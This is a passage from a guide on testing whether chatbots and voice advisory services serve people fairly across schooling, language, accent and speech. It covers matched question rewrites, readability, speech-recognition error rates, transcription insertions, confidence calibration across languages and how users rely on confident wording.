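To isolate the effect of how a question is written, a team needs several versions of it with the same correct answer. The versions below come from one invented health question.

| Version | Question |
|---|---|
| Tidy | My daughter is two. She has had diarrhoea for three days and has not urinated since last night. Should I take her to the clinic today? |
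| Spelling | my dauter is two she has diarea for 3 days and has not urinate since last nite shud i take her to clinic today |
| Second-language grammar | My daughter have two years. Since three days she has diarrhoea and since last night she not urinate. I should take her to clinic today? |
| Everyday words | My little girl's two. She's had the runs three days and hasn't peed since last night. Should I take her to the clinic today? |
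| Buried in a story | We were at my mother's and the bus home was late. My daughter, she is two, has had diarrhoea for three days. My mother blames the mangoes. She has not urinated since last night. Should I take her to the clinic today? |
| Faulty rewrite | My daughter is two and has diarrhoea for some days. She is not urinating much. What to do? |

The correct answer to the first five is yes, because a small child who has stopped urinating may be dangerously dehydrated. The last version omits how long the child has been ill and changes "has not urinated since last night" to "not urinating much". If a model gave less urgent advice, it would be responding to different facts, but the team would attribute the difference to the bad English. In the story version, "she" might briefly seem to mean the grandmother, so a careful team would repeat "my daughter" in that sentence.

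Published tests contain similar accidents. In Lou and Shin's example, randomly swapping letters changed a valuation made "on demand" into one with "no demand". For MedPerturb, a model was instructed to add words such as "possibly" and "maybe" to patients' messages, but a patient who possibly has chest pain is describing something different from one who has it. Zhang and colleagues had a model remove irrelevant details about the user, but it sometimes removed relevant ones, such as "woman" from a question about what it means when a woman has short hair.

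A team can catch most of these faults before testing. Someone who hasn't seen the tidy version lists the facts and the request in each rewrite, and an expert confirms that the correct answer is the same. Before seeing the models' answers, the team must repair or discard any version that fails, or it may be tempted to discard inconvenient results. An average score for preserved meaning is not enough because, as with translations, a few bad rewrites can create a gap.

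Real messages are better to start from than invented mistakes. The team can collect questions, with consent, from people with little schooling and ask an editor to tidy the wording without adding information. An editor who guesses at a missing fact will make the tidied question easier to answer and exaggerate the gap between the two versions.

Messages that leave out a necessary fact belong in a separate test, because they have no definite answer even when rewritten clearly with the same meaning. The model should usually ask for the missing fact. Lou and Shin cite a study in which models silently assumed missing details 41.1% of the time.

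The team can pair every version of each matched question with each of two biographies to separate the effect of the writing from the effect of the profile. The accuracy figures below are invented to illustrate this.

| | Neutral profile | Profile mentions little schooling |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy question | 90% | 87% |
| Untidy question | 84% | 76% |

The profile alone lowers accuracy by three points and the writing alone by six, but together they lower it by 14. The team could not tell what to fix by comparing only the 90% with the 76%. If it stopped sending the profile to the model, accuracy on untidy questions would rise from 76% to 84%. Closing the remaining six-point gap would take a model that handles untidy writing better. Spoken questions also differ in phrasing, for example in their restarts and missing punctuation (see "Testing systems that people speak to").

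### Answers that are correct but too hard to read

A grader marks an answer as correct even if the person who asked can't understand it. Suppose the chatbot could answer the mother's question with either "Reduced urination suggests dehydration, so your daughter requires medical attention today" or "Your girl is losing too much water. Take her to the clinic today." Both give the right advice, so they get the same accuracy score.

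The Flesch–Kincaid formula estimates the US school grade needed to read an English text:

grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

The first answer has 11 words and 26 syllables in one sentence, which gives a grade of 16.6, around the end of a university degree. The second has 13 words and 17 syllables in two sentences, which gives 2.4. Scores for such short texts are rough, and the formula doesn't measure meaning. "Give her ORS" gets a very low grade, but it is useless to a parent who doesn't know that ORS is a drink of salts and sugar for dehydration.

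It is therefore better to test answers on people, by showing each answer to members of the group and asking them to explain in their own words what they would do. If 90% of a chatbot's answers are correct and readers can explain 60% of those, only 54 in every hundred are both correct and understood. A less accurate chatbot, with 86% of its answers correct and 85% of those understood, would reach 73. No written answer will work for people who can't read a simple sentence.

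Simplifying an answer can also make it wrong. Zhang and colleagues told models to adapt their style to a high-school student or someone with a PhD. This widened the gap in reading level between the answers, but on two of the three question sets it also widened the gap in quality. When they instead had the model write the answer first, change only its presentation and check that the meaning was the same, reading levels still differed but quality stayed nearly equal. A team that plans to offer simpler answers should grade the simplified text, because people will act on it.

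Whether plain vocabulary is a fault depends on the reader. FABLE counts a limited vocabulary as a weakness, which makes sense for a job application that an employer will read. But a farmer with little English who asks how to store maize may be better off with short, common words. The team should decide who will read each kind of answer before it counts simpler language as worse service.

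## Testing systems that people speak to

People who can't read or type have to ask aloud and listen to the reply, so no written test covers them. Collis and colleagues report that WhatsApp suited younger and more digitally confident farmers in Kenya and Bihar, but that telephone lines "proved indispensable" for reaching women farmers and the elderly. A telephone line works on a basic handset without internet access. The paper doesn't give the number of people each channel reached, so this is the teams' experience rather than a measured effect.

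A voice service can still be hard to use. In the survey of people who used these farm advisers, 33% said the information was not easy to understand, and farmers with less schooling were more likely to say so. The share is probably higher among typical smallholders, because 30% of those surveyed had a university degree or similar qualification.

### The path of a spoken question

Collis and colleagues describe a bean farmer in Embu County, Kenya, who calls and asks in Swahili when to plant. Speech recognition turns the audio into Swahili text, and translation software turns that into English. A language model looks up the weather forecast and a planting calendar, then writes an answer. The software translates the answer into Swahili, and a synthetic voice reads it out. The farmer hears it five to eight seconds after asking. The table lists a possible failure at each step.

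| Step | Possible failure | What the caller hears |
|---|---|---|
| Phone line | The system mistakes a pause for the end of the question | An answer to half the question |
| Speech recognition | "Mushraum", a Hindi pronunciation of "mushroom", becomes "machchharon" | Advice about mosquitoes |
| Translation into English | A spelling of the Hindi word for paddy becomes "money" | Advice about money |
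| Language model | It uses an old planting calendar | A wrong date, fluently stated |
| Translation back | A unit of measurement changes | A wrong dose, fluently stated |
| Synthetic speech | The voice mispronounces a product name | The name of a different product |

The farm-adviser teams saw both Hindi errors in practice. A farmer who asked about mushrooms will notice an answer about mosquitoes. But if the recogniser replaces one pesticide with another, the caller may hear good advice about the wrong product. Callers can't look back at the question as someone typing could, because they never see what the system wrote down.

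The language model can't detect the problem either. It usually receives plain text, with no sign of which words the recogniser transcribed with low confidence, so it has little basis for hedging. A model that is well calibrated on typed questions can still give wrong answers confidently over the phone.

Two components that each work well can also work poorly when combined. One team collected 275 hours of speech from more than 500 farmers to build a recogniser for Gikuyu, a Kenyan language, and it was the best available at the time. When the team added machine translation, the quality was much poorer. Collis and colleagues suspect the cause was the accent marks on Gikuyu vowels, which programs write in different ways. Native speakers can read either form, but the translation software produced substantially different English for each.

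Some newer models process audio directly, without a transcript. Jung and Choi (2026), in *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*, found that such a model answered noisy Korean questions better than a recogniser paired with a language model of about the same size. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) gives examples from voice commands in noise. In one, a recogniser transcribed "Heat down" as "Feet down", which led to the wrong action. The direct model could often recover the intended command, but in another case it replaced "rap" with "rock". The cause of a bad answer is also harder to find without a transcript to check.

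### What a word error rate means for one question

A word error rate of 4% sounds low, but a question contains many words. If every word has the same chance *p* of being wrong, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in a question of *n* words is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At a word error rate of 4%, a 12-word question has a 39% chance of containing at least one error. That chance rises to 72% at a 10% error rate and 97% at 25%.

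These figures are rough because errors cluster. A passing lorry can drown out four words in a row, and an unfamiliar accent can affect a whole call. At a 10% error rate, 100 questions of 12 words contain 120 errors. If these all came in runs of four, they would affect at most 30 questions, not the 72 that the formula predicts. Most of the errors would also tend to fall on the same callers. Word error rate also isn't quite a probability, because the error count includes words that nobody spoke. A recogniser that adds 15 words to a 12-word question has an error rate above 100%.

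Word error rate also gives every word the same weight. Suppose a caller asks, "Can my mother take the hydroxyzine with the tea before the meal?" If the recogniser drops "the" all three times, the rate is 25%, but the meaning stays the same. If it writes "hydralazine" for "hydroxyzine", the rate is only 8%, but the question is now about a drug for high blood pressure instead of one for itching and anxiety.

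In many languages, part of a speech recogniser's measured error is only a difference in spelling. Indian languages, for example, often have several accepted spellings for a borrowed English word. *Towards Orthographically-Informed Evaluation of Speech Recognition Systems for Indian Languages* (Bhogale, Javed and colleagues, 2026) reports that accepting all of these spellings lowered error rates by 6.3 percentage points on average. It also narrowed the gap between two recognisers from 18.1 points to 11.5, so strict spelling had overstated the better one's advantage.

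Yoruba has a related problem, because word error rate counts a word with one wrong tone as completely wrong. In *Linguistically Informed Evaluation of Multilingual ASR for African Languages* (Chen, Adeleke and Downey, 2026), the Yoruba error rate was 78.8% by word but 30.5% by character, and tones were the hardest feature to recognise. A wrong tone can change a word's meaning, since many Yoruba words differ only in tone. A team therefore needs to count errors separately for the words the answer depends on, such as names, numbers and "not".

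### Accents and invented words

Koenecke and colleagues reported in 2020 that five commercial speech recognisers made roughly twice as many errors for Black speakers as for white speakers. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) tested whether this had changed now that many recognisers contain a large language model. They ran nine recognisers on about 43,000 English recordings from two collections. In Common Voice, volunteers read sentences aloud and state their accent. In Fair-Speech, people in the United States respond to the same prompts, so differences in vocabulary can't explain the gaps between groups.

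The results for Whisper, OpenAI's widely used open recogniser, show how an upgrade can harm one group.

| Whisper version | Error rate, all Common Voice speakers | US accent | Indian accent | Words inserted, Indian accent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 16.6% | 11.5% | 17.6% | 3.22% |
| Medium | 12.6% | 8.8% | 13.2% | 1.53% |
| Large-v3 | 11.0% | 7.5% | 19.0% | 9.62% |

A team that moved from the medium version to large-v3 would have seen the overall error rate fall but the rate for Indian-accented speakers rise by almost half. Most of that rise came from words that nobody had said. Large-v3 inserted 9.62 words for every 100 spoken in an Indian accent, compared with 0.96 in a US accent. All five recognisers with a built-in large language model inserted fewer than 3.1 words per 100 on the same Indian-accented recordings.

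Large-v3 inserted 495 words across 511 Indian-accented recordings. About 43% were in loops, such as "the 1st day of the 1st day of", and 48% completed a sentence grammatically. The other 9% changed the meaning. In one case, "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys" became "perhaps we should just go and see what happens". A loop can add many words to one recording, so the insertion rate doesn't give the share of callers affected. Software can easily detect loops, but a fluency check would miss the sea monkeys error. In a 2024 study of Whisper, Koenecke and colleagues found invented text in about 1% of transcripts and judged 38% of those cases harmful.

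All nine speech recognisers tested on the Fair-Speech dataset had their highest error rate for Black speakers, out of seven ethnic groups. The number of errors Black speakers faced and the size of the gap between groups both varied by recogniser.

| Recogniser | Black speakers | White speakers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B (Alibaba) | 8.45% | 2.79% | 3.0 |
| Whisper-large-v3 (OpenAI) | 10.25% | 9.42% | 1.1 |
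| Granite-Speech-8B (IBM) | 12.1% | 7.6% | 1.6 |

Of the nine models, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B made the fewest errors for Black speakers but had the second-widest ratio between the two groups' error rates. Whisper-large-v3 had the most equal error rates, but Qwen transcribed both groups more accurately (see "Choosing the groups to compare and the figures to report").

Ginjala and colleagues then degraded the recordings, and the gaps changed in ways the clean results didn't predict. With moderate background noise, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B's error rate for Indian accents rose from 7.8% to 11.3%, while its rate for Canadian accents fell slightly. Long silences interrupted Whisper-large-v3's loops, which lowered its error rate for Indian accents from 19.2% to 14.5%, but they raised its rate for English accents from 7.7% to 30.4%. When the researchers erased 30% of the sound, relative gaps between ethnic groups shrank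 for every recogniser, but only because transcripts were bad for every group.

The researchers added the faults artificially, one at a time, to English that people had read aloud or spoken in response to a prompt. These changes may not be the same size in phone calls, but they are a good reason to test each group in realistic noise.

Pauses and quiet speech matter on telephone lines meant to reach older callers. Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, tested two smaller versions of Whisper on 83 older Americans reading commands to a voice assistant. After adjustment for age and other traits, error rates were about 14 points higher for people with dementia than for those with normal cognition, but not significantly higher for people with mild cognitive impairment. Quieter speech led to more errors.

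### Error rates in African and South Asian languages

For some African languages, speech recognition is now good enough for a practical service. *AfriVox-v2* (Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji, 2026) tested five recognisers on unscripted speech. The table gives word error rates for Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Sahara-v2, a recogniser tuned for Africa.

| Language | Gemini 3 Flash | Sahara-v2 |
|---|---|---|
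| Swahili | 7.6% | 7.1% |
| Kinyarwanda | 16.5% | 6.6% |
| Zulu | 23.7% | 25.6% |
| Hausa | 26.9% | 28.5% |
| Yoruba | 29.6% | 27.1% |
| Luganda | 31.5% | 39.3% |
| Igbo | 42.5% | 28.7% |
| Average of 14 languages | 32.1% | 23.8% |

Sahara-v2 has the best average but does worse than Gemini in Zulu, Hausa and Luganda, so a team should choose a recogniser for each language. The three researchers tested all the models under the same conditions, but they work for Intron Health, which makes Sahara-v2, so a buyer should still repeat the comparison.

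Awobade and colleagues warn that numbers and names remain a major source of error. Their measure only partly supports this, because it counts all the errors in any sentence that contains a number. Sahara-v2's error rate was 20.3% for those sentences and 16.1% for general speech, but Gemini's was slightly lower for sentences with numbers than for general speech. These rates don't show how often the numbers themselves were wrong, which matters to a caller asking about a dose or a loan.

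The choice of recogniser matters even more among those that anyone can download. *PazaBench* (Muchai, Mwangi and colleagues, 2026) compared 52 of them on 39 African languages. The best two, both from Meta's Omnilingual family, had median word error rates of 32% and 34%. Whisper-large-v3 had 98%, so its transcripts would be useless in most of these languages. Extra training brings limited gains when recordings are scarce. In *Nufo* (Keli, Sanogo and colleagues, 2026), which tests Ewe, a West African language with millions of speakers, two recognisers still had error rates of 38% and 40% after training on Ewe speech.

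India has better tests, and they show wide differences within the country. For *Voice of India*, Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues (2026) collected unscripted two-person calls from 36,691 people in 15 languages and used them to test 14 systems. Sarvam Audio, the best overall, had error rates of 5.0% in Hindi, 14.2% in Tamil, 20.9% in Bhojpuri and 24.8% in Maithili. Average error rates ranged from about 4% in one district to 44% in another. They were especially high for people who had moved, with rates of 55–65% for speakers of Chhattisgarhi, a central Indian language, who lived in the southern state of Tamil Nadu. Differences between income groups were small.

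These figures may be too favourable for a telephone service. Contributors recorded their calls through an online platform, often on cheap smartphones, so people with only a basic phone could not have taken part. The researchers also removed segments with poor sound. Recognition was worse for very short utterances, about the length of "yes" or the name of a crop. Amazon's recogniser had an error rate of 18.7% on utterances under two seconds, compared with 10.5% on those longer than five seconds.

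*Vimarsha* (Bhogale, Anand and colleagues, 2026) covers 22 Indian languages. The best systems' error rates rose from about 10–15% on field recordings to 27–34% on clips from internet videos. The researchers chose these clips for their difficulty, partly by looking for audio on which recognisers disagreed, so the higher rates come from a stress test. Gemini 3 Pro's error rate was more than five percentage points higher for speakers with no schooling than for graduates, a gap largely absent in the other systems. On very slow speech, the lowest error rate of any system was 67.4%.

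Many languages have no error rates to report. *SraVaani 1.0* (2026) describes a speech recogniser for Indian languages and lists 44 tribal and regional languages with no competing recogniser and only one public collection of test speech. A team that wants to serve speakers of these languages will have to record its own test speech.

### From the transcript to the final answer

A better transcript doesn't always lead to a better answer, so a team needs to measure both. For *VākQA*, Akkiraju, Kolluru and colleagues (2026) took 2,001 spoken questions from quiz videos in Telugu, a language of southern India. They gave the questions in several forms to Gemini 2.5 Flash. A model judge, which they had compared with human graders, scored the answers from 1 to 5.

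| What Gemini received | Average score |
|---|---|
| Human transcript in Telugu | 3.63 |
| Human translation into English | 3.52 |
| Recogniser's transcript in Telugu | 3.40 or 3.09, depending on the recogniser |
| Telugu audio | 3.28 |
| Human transcript, machine-translated into English | 2.74 with one of the translation programs |
| Recogniser's transcript, machine-translated into English | 2.44–2.80 |

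Compared with the human transcript, audio input made 21.2% of the answers worse and 13.1% better. Asked for the state fruit of Telangana, Gemini named a festival, apparently because it confused the Telugu words for "fruit" and "festival". Taking the audio directly scored between the two recognisers, so unlike in the Korean study, it was not clearly better than transcribing it first. A team has to compare both designs in its own language.

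The better recogniser had a word error rate of about 30%, but its transcripts made only 11.9% of the answers worse. Gemini could evidently interpret many garbled questions. It failed when the recogniser got the key word wrong. For example, the recogniser turned "What causes ringworm?" into a question about hunting, and Gemini answered "heat" instead of "fungus".

Machine translation lowered scores more than speech recognition errors did. Scores fell by 0.9 points when one program translated a perfect transcript, compared with 0.2 points from the better recogniser's errors. A human translation lowered them by only 0.1 points, so most of the loss came from the translation software rather than from asking in English. If a language model can already answer in the caller's language, removing the translation step may help more than using a better recogniser.

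A stronger language model does not reliably compensate for speech recognition errors. Jung and Choi found that these errors reduced the performance of strong and weak language models by about the same proportion, and that one wrong character could change the meaning of a Korean question. A model can correct more errors if it receives several possible transcripts. Hao, Amooie and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?*, gave GPT-5.1 the five likeliest transcripts of each sentence in West Frisian, a minority language of the Netherlands. The word error rate fell from 13.5% to 8.9%, but the model introduced 422 new errors while fixing 1,751, about one for every four fixes. A corrected transcript may therefore contain words the caller never said, even if it reads well.

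Even a perfect transcript of speech differs from a typed question. Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, tested five small open models on simulated versions of both. They used a language model to reword written test questions as people might say them, or as dictation software might tidy up that speech, and added typical keyboard errors to other copies. Accuracy fell by an average of 9.7% for the spoken versions and 3.0% for the typed ones, relative to the original wording.

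Much of this difference comes from compressing spoken questions into textbook language, which cut accuracy by 24.1% and sometimes changed a question's meaning. Without that type of rewrite, the average loss for speech is 6.8%. Deleting "um" and "like" from the conversational versions didn't help, so developers should be wary of software that tidies questions before they reach the model.

The model did worse with speech than with typing only when it had to construct an answer, as in arithmetic or programming. There was no difference on multiple-choice questions. A team that tests its system by reading multiple-choice questions aloud could therefore miss a weakness that affects callers, who rarely offer a list of options. The study used only English and no real audio, and Hu and colleagues say its figures should not be applied to the strongest commercial models.

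### A test with real callers

The following procedure combines the checks that these studies made separately.

1. Recruit callers from every group on the team's list, including people who cannot read, older people and migrants. Ask them to call with a question of their own. If the team needs everyone to ask about the same thing, it can use a picture or describe a situation aloud. A written script excludes people who cannot read and makes recognition easier. In *Vimarsha*, Gemini 3 Pro's error rate was 22% on read speech and nearly 39% on conversation. Researchers in Rwanda also collected clinical questions as voice recordings (see "Comparing the system with the help people already have").

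2. Have people use their own phones on the real line, from places where they would normally call, such as a field or a market. Note the background noise, and check whether the system interrupts slow speakers.

3. Ask two speakers of the language to transcribe each call, list the accepted spellings and mark the words that decide the answer. Report errors in those words and invented words separately from the overall word error rate.

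4. Give the language model both the human transcript and the recogniser's transcript, and have experts grade the answers without knowing which is which. If the service translates questions, grade the answers with and without translation.

5. Play the spoken answer to the caller, and ask what they heard and what they would do next.

The fourth step shows where a gap between groups arises. The accuracy figures in this example are invented.

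| What the language model receives | Standard dialect | Northern dialect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human transcript | 90% | 86% | 4 points |
| Recogniser's transcript | 84% | 66% | 18 points |
| Recogniser's transcript, translated | 81% | 58% | 23 points |

Recognition adds 14 points to the gap and translation adds five. The other four points would remain even if the recogniser made no errors.

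The team should also test whether reading the question back catches errors. Cohn and colleagues propose that users or caregivers correct transcripts, but did not test this. On a phone line, the system would say what it understood and ask the caller to confirm it before answering.

When a system repeats a caller's question to confirm it, the wording affects whether the caller notices a mistake. Someone who said "hydroxyzine" may think "You are asking about hydralazine" sounds right, but has a better chance of objecting to "You are asking about a medicine for high blood pressure". The system should also read back the version of the question that the language model will answer. If the speech recogniser transcribes the Hindi word for "paddy" correctly but the translation software turns it into "money", repeating the Hindi transcript would hide the mistake. Translating the English question back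 into Hindi would be more likely to reveal it.

Suppose the system mishears a decisive word in 20 of 100 calls, and 14 of those callers catch the error when the system reads their question back. Six errors go uncaught. If five of the other 80 callers reject a question that the system understood correctly, 19 callers in total have to repeat themselves. The team should measure both uncaught errors and repeats for each group, since some callers will say yes out of politeness, and the recogniser can mishear a short "no".

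Reading back also takes time. The farm-adviser teams struggled to keep the wait for a spoken answer below five seconds, and one team cut its average from around four minutes to just under ten seconds. The team testing the system should count how many callers hang up during the read-back. After two failed attempts, the system should pass the call to a person if one is available, because a recogniser that has failed twice with a caller will probably fail again.

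## Whether confidence and trust fall when accuracy falls

A chatbot that makes more errors in one language does less damage there if it also sounds less sure and its users respond by checking its answers. But users may ignore a warning, and even careful users can't pick out the bad answers if every answer sounds equally certain. A team therefore has to test, in each group, whether the chatbot sounds less sure when it is more likely to be wrong and whether users then check more.

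### Measuring a confidence signal

When a model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option, and researchers treat the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence. Users don't see this number, but a developer can use it to decide when to warn them. Researchers can also ask the model to state a percentage or to use words such as "probably", which is closer to what users see.

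Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far confidence is from accuracy. The researcher sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, finds the difference between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the differences:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Here is an invented example with 100 answers.

| Average confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Difference |
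|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 10 points |
| 70% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 0 points |
| 50% | 20 | 6 | 30% | 20 points |

The ECE is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 20 = 9 percentage points. The formula uses the absolute value of each difference, so it doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. If 14 of the 20 least confident answers had been correct, the chatbot would have been underconfident in that bin instead of overconfident, but the ECE would still be 9 points.

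A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) gives the example of a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence on every question, which makes its ECE close to zero. The usual measure of how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random confidence scores 0.5 on average, and perfect separation scores 1. The chatbot in the table scores 0.70.

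### Confidence outside English

*Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured both properties in eight families of open models, using a general-knowledge exam in English and 14 human translations. The table shows five of the families.

| Model | ECE, English | ECE, other languages | AUROC, English | AUROC, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 4.6 | 23.1 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
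| DeepSeek | 9.1 | 26.2 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Aya | 20.7 | 26.8 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3 | 12.1 | 13.7 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Olmo3 | 28.7 | 27.2 | 0.65 | 0.56 |

In all eight families, confidence separated right from wrong answers less well outside English, with AUROC lower by 0.06 to 0.16. ECE was worse outside English in every family except Olmo3, which was badly calibrated in English too. Qwen3, whose developers trained it on text in 119 languages, had an ECE gap of less than two points, but its AUROC was still 0.09 lower outside English. A team that looked only at ECE might miss that Qwen3's confidence was less useful in other languages.

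LLaMA3 was underconfident outside English. Across all the languages, its confidence averaged 36%, although it answered 43% of the questions correctly. Aya, which was built for multilingual use, averaged 77% confidence with 49% accuracy and was overconfident even in English. Lowering confidence for every language except English would therefore help Aya but make LLaMA3 more underconfident, and users might then ignore its correct answers.

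LLaMA3's ECE in Yoruba was 8.2 points, better than in any other language except English. But the model answered only 27% of the Yoruba questions correctly, when guessing would have got 25%, and its AUROC was 0.58. Its confidence was low on nearly every question, which would justify a general warning to Yoruba speakers but gives little help in identifying the correct answers.

The gap also appears outside multiple-choice questions. When LLaMA3 wrote its own answers to factual questions and arithmetic problems, its ECE, averaged over four ways of measuring confidence, was about twice as high in other languages as in English.

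Grimbly tested how well the confidence of seven open models separated correct answers from wrong ones, and found an AUROC of 0.60 in 16 African languages and 0.82 in English. The models were also only half as accurate in the African languages, which makes the gap harder to interpret, because confidence separates answers poorly on hard questions in any language. When Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, so that accuracy matched, the gap almost disappeared. When it instead compared questions of equal difficulty in English, 54% to 91% of the gap remained, but the models still answered those questions less accurately in the African languages. The models' confidence may be a worse guide to correctness in these languages, or the questions may just be harder for the models there.

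Either way, the model's confidence was of little practical use. A model that answered only the questions it was most confident about could answer 7.6% of the African-language questions before its error rate exceeded its English one (see "Narrowing a gap and monitoring it after launch"). If its confidence had ranked the same answers perfectly, it could have answered 51%. Grimbly also corrected the confidence figures for each language, which cut the average ECE from 43 points to about 5 but left the 7.6% unchanged, because the correction didn't change how the answers ranked by confidence.

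Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) found in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* that English was the best calibrated of seven well-resourced languages. Calibration still differed between languages after they adjusted for accuracy, so harder questions are probably not the whole explanation.

A model's stated confidence tends to be less reliable than its internal probabilities. In multiple-choice tests by Terranova and colleagues, stated percentages had the worst calibration of all the methods, and phrases such as "probably" did somewhat better. Grimbly found that the expected calibration error of stated percentages was 13 points higher than that of internal probabilities in the African languages, but about the same in English. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, may contribute. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language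 Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports that this tuning made models overconfident in low-resource languages absent from the tuning data, without making them more accurate.

### Whether error detectors fail too

A developer can add a separate program that flags probable errors. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) tested whether such detectors get worse when the model does. They asked four open models for simple facts, such as the capital of a county, in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, and gave them exam questions in every language except Urdu. The best detectors were small programs trained to recognise wrong answers from the model's internal activity. Other detectors compared several answers to the same question, since invented answers tend to vary.

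The table shows averages for one of the best detectors. The Bengali figures are calculated from the percentage falls that Datta and colleagues report.

| Questions | Model accuracy, English | Model accuracy, Bengali | Detector AUROC, English | Detector AUROC, Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 77% | 28% | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Humanities exam | 66% | 42% | 0.79 | 0.62 |

On questions about capital cities, the models lost 64% of their accuracy, while the detector lost only 6% of its AUROC. Datta and colleagues conclude that performance in low-resource languages falls much less for detectors than for models. This is convincing for simple facts, but the percentages understate the detector's decline because a useless detector still has an AUROC of 0.5. On the humanities exam, the detector and the models each lost about 60% of their advantage over chance.

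The detector also needs training data in the language where it will be used. Detectors trained only on English answers scored between 0.52 and 0.56 on questions about capital cities in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, barely better than chance. Adding answers in those languages to the training data recovered most of the lost performance. The experiment used about 2,000 graded answers per language for this task, which is a lot for a small team to collect in Hausa. The best detectors also need access to the model's internal activity, which companies often don't give to outside developers.

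Even if a detector catches wrong answers equally well in two languages, more errors will go unflagged in the language where the model is less accurate. Suppose it flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones in both English and Bengali. If the model is 77% accurate in English and 28% accurate in Bengali, 7% of the unflagged English answers would be wrong, compared with 39% of the unflagged Bengali answers. A user who learned to trust unflagged answers in English would be badly misled in Bengali.

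### Strong wording and reliance in five languages

Users mostly judge confidence from wording. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou tested GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models, all from 2024, on 7,494 exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. Each prompt included ten sample answers, half with phrases of certainty and half with phrases of doubt, to get the model to use such a phrase in its own answer. Three people per language then rated GPT-4o's phrases as weak ("I think"), moderate ("It is most likely") or strong ("I am 100% sure").

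Of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers, 11% were wrong in English and 18% in Mandarin. These answers were still slightly more likely to be accurate than its other answers. For the Llama models, accuracy did not differ significantly between strongly worded answers and others.

These percentages are shares of the strongly worded answers, not of all answers. GPT-4o worded 42% of its English answers strongly, compared with 80% of its Mandarin ones. Multiplying the two shares gives a confident-error rate of about 5% of all answers in English and 14% in Mandarin. The Mandarin error rate is thus 1.6 times the English one among strongly worded answers, but the confident-error rate is about three times as high. The prompts affected both rates, because models seldom use strong wording unless asked. They usually answer plainly, and people tend to rely on plain answers even more than on strongly worded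 ones.

The researchers then tested how people respond by recruiting 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese, all with advanced language skills. Each person saw 30 difficult geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. Each question came with only the beginning of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's...", and the person chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer. The researchers left out Mandarin because the models had produced too few weak phrases in it.

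| Language | GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong | How often people relied on strong wording | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11% | 66% | 7% |
| French | 16% | 55% | 9% |
| German | 15% | 62% | 10% |
| Japanese | 15% | 79% | 12% |
| Mandarin | 18% | Not tested | Not tested |

The last column estimates how often someone would rely on a strongly worded answer that was wrong. Japanese had the highest figure, even though GPT-4o hedged far more in Japanese, where 59% of its phrases were weak. Hedging protected people less than it seems to, because they relied more on Japanese answers than on English ones at every strength of wording, including "I think". The same people answered in both languages, so the difference can't come from one group being more trusting than the other.

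The participants risked little by relying on a wrong answer about geography. They also never saw the answer, which might have looked implausible. All five languages are high-resource, so the study provides no direct evidence about speakers of Hausa or Yoruba.

Terranova and colleagues measured how confident an AI seemed to native speakers of seven languages. In each language, between 7 and 10 people rated 80 answers with varied wording. Hindi and Italian readers rated the least confident answers higher than readers of the other languages did, while Japanese readers gave the lowest ratings to the most confident answers. People can notice that an AI sounds unsure and still rely on it, especially in a language where speakers routinely soften what they say, so the Japanese ratings don't necessarily contradict the heavier reliance on Japanese answers. A model wrote the phrases in each language,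 so some of the Hindi ones may actually have been stronger than their counterparts. Even so, a developer shouldn't assume that a translated English warning will have the same effect.

### Schooling and experience of AI

*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain, 2025) reports the most direct test of reliance among people with limited schooling. The participants were 61 village health workers in the Indian state of Rajasthan, all women who had never used a chatbot based on a language model. More than 80% had no university degree. Each woman looked at four mock chatbot conversations with either correct or incorrect advice and decided whether to follow it.

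On routine questions, such as when to give a vaccine, the women followed 85% of the correct advice and 59% of the wrong advice. On harder questions, such as what to do when a family refuses a hospital birth, they followed 62% of the wrong advice. The chatbot's voice made a large difference. The table shows the results for routine questions.

| Chatbot's voice | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
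|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 82% | 56% |
| What most local health workers do | 87% | 57% |
| A story about a fellow health worker | 75% | 90% |
| The health department | 90% | 9% |

The women chose the fellow worker's voice in 53 of 61 comparisons. A team that picked the most popular design would have picked the one whose wrong advice people followed most. Several women said that the official tone made them slow down and compare the advice with what they knew. However, the percentages come from few decisions, since the 90% is 18 out of 20 and the 9% is one out of 11.

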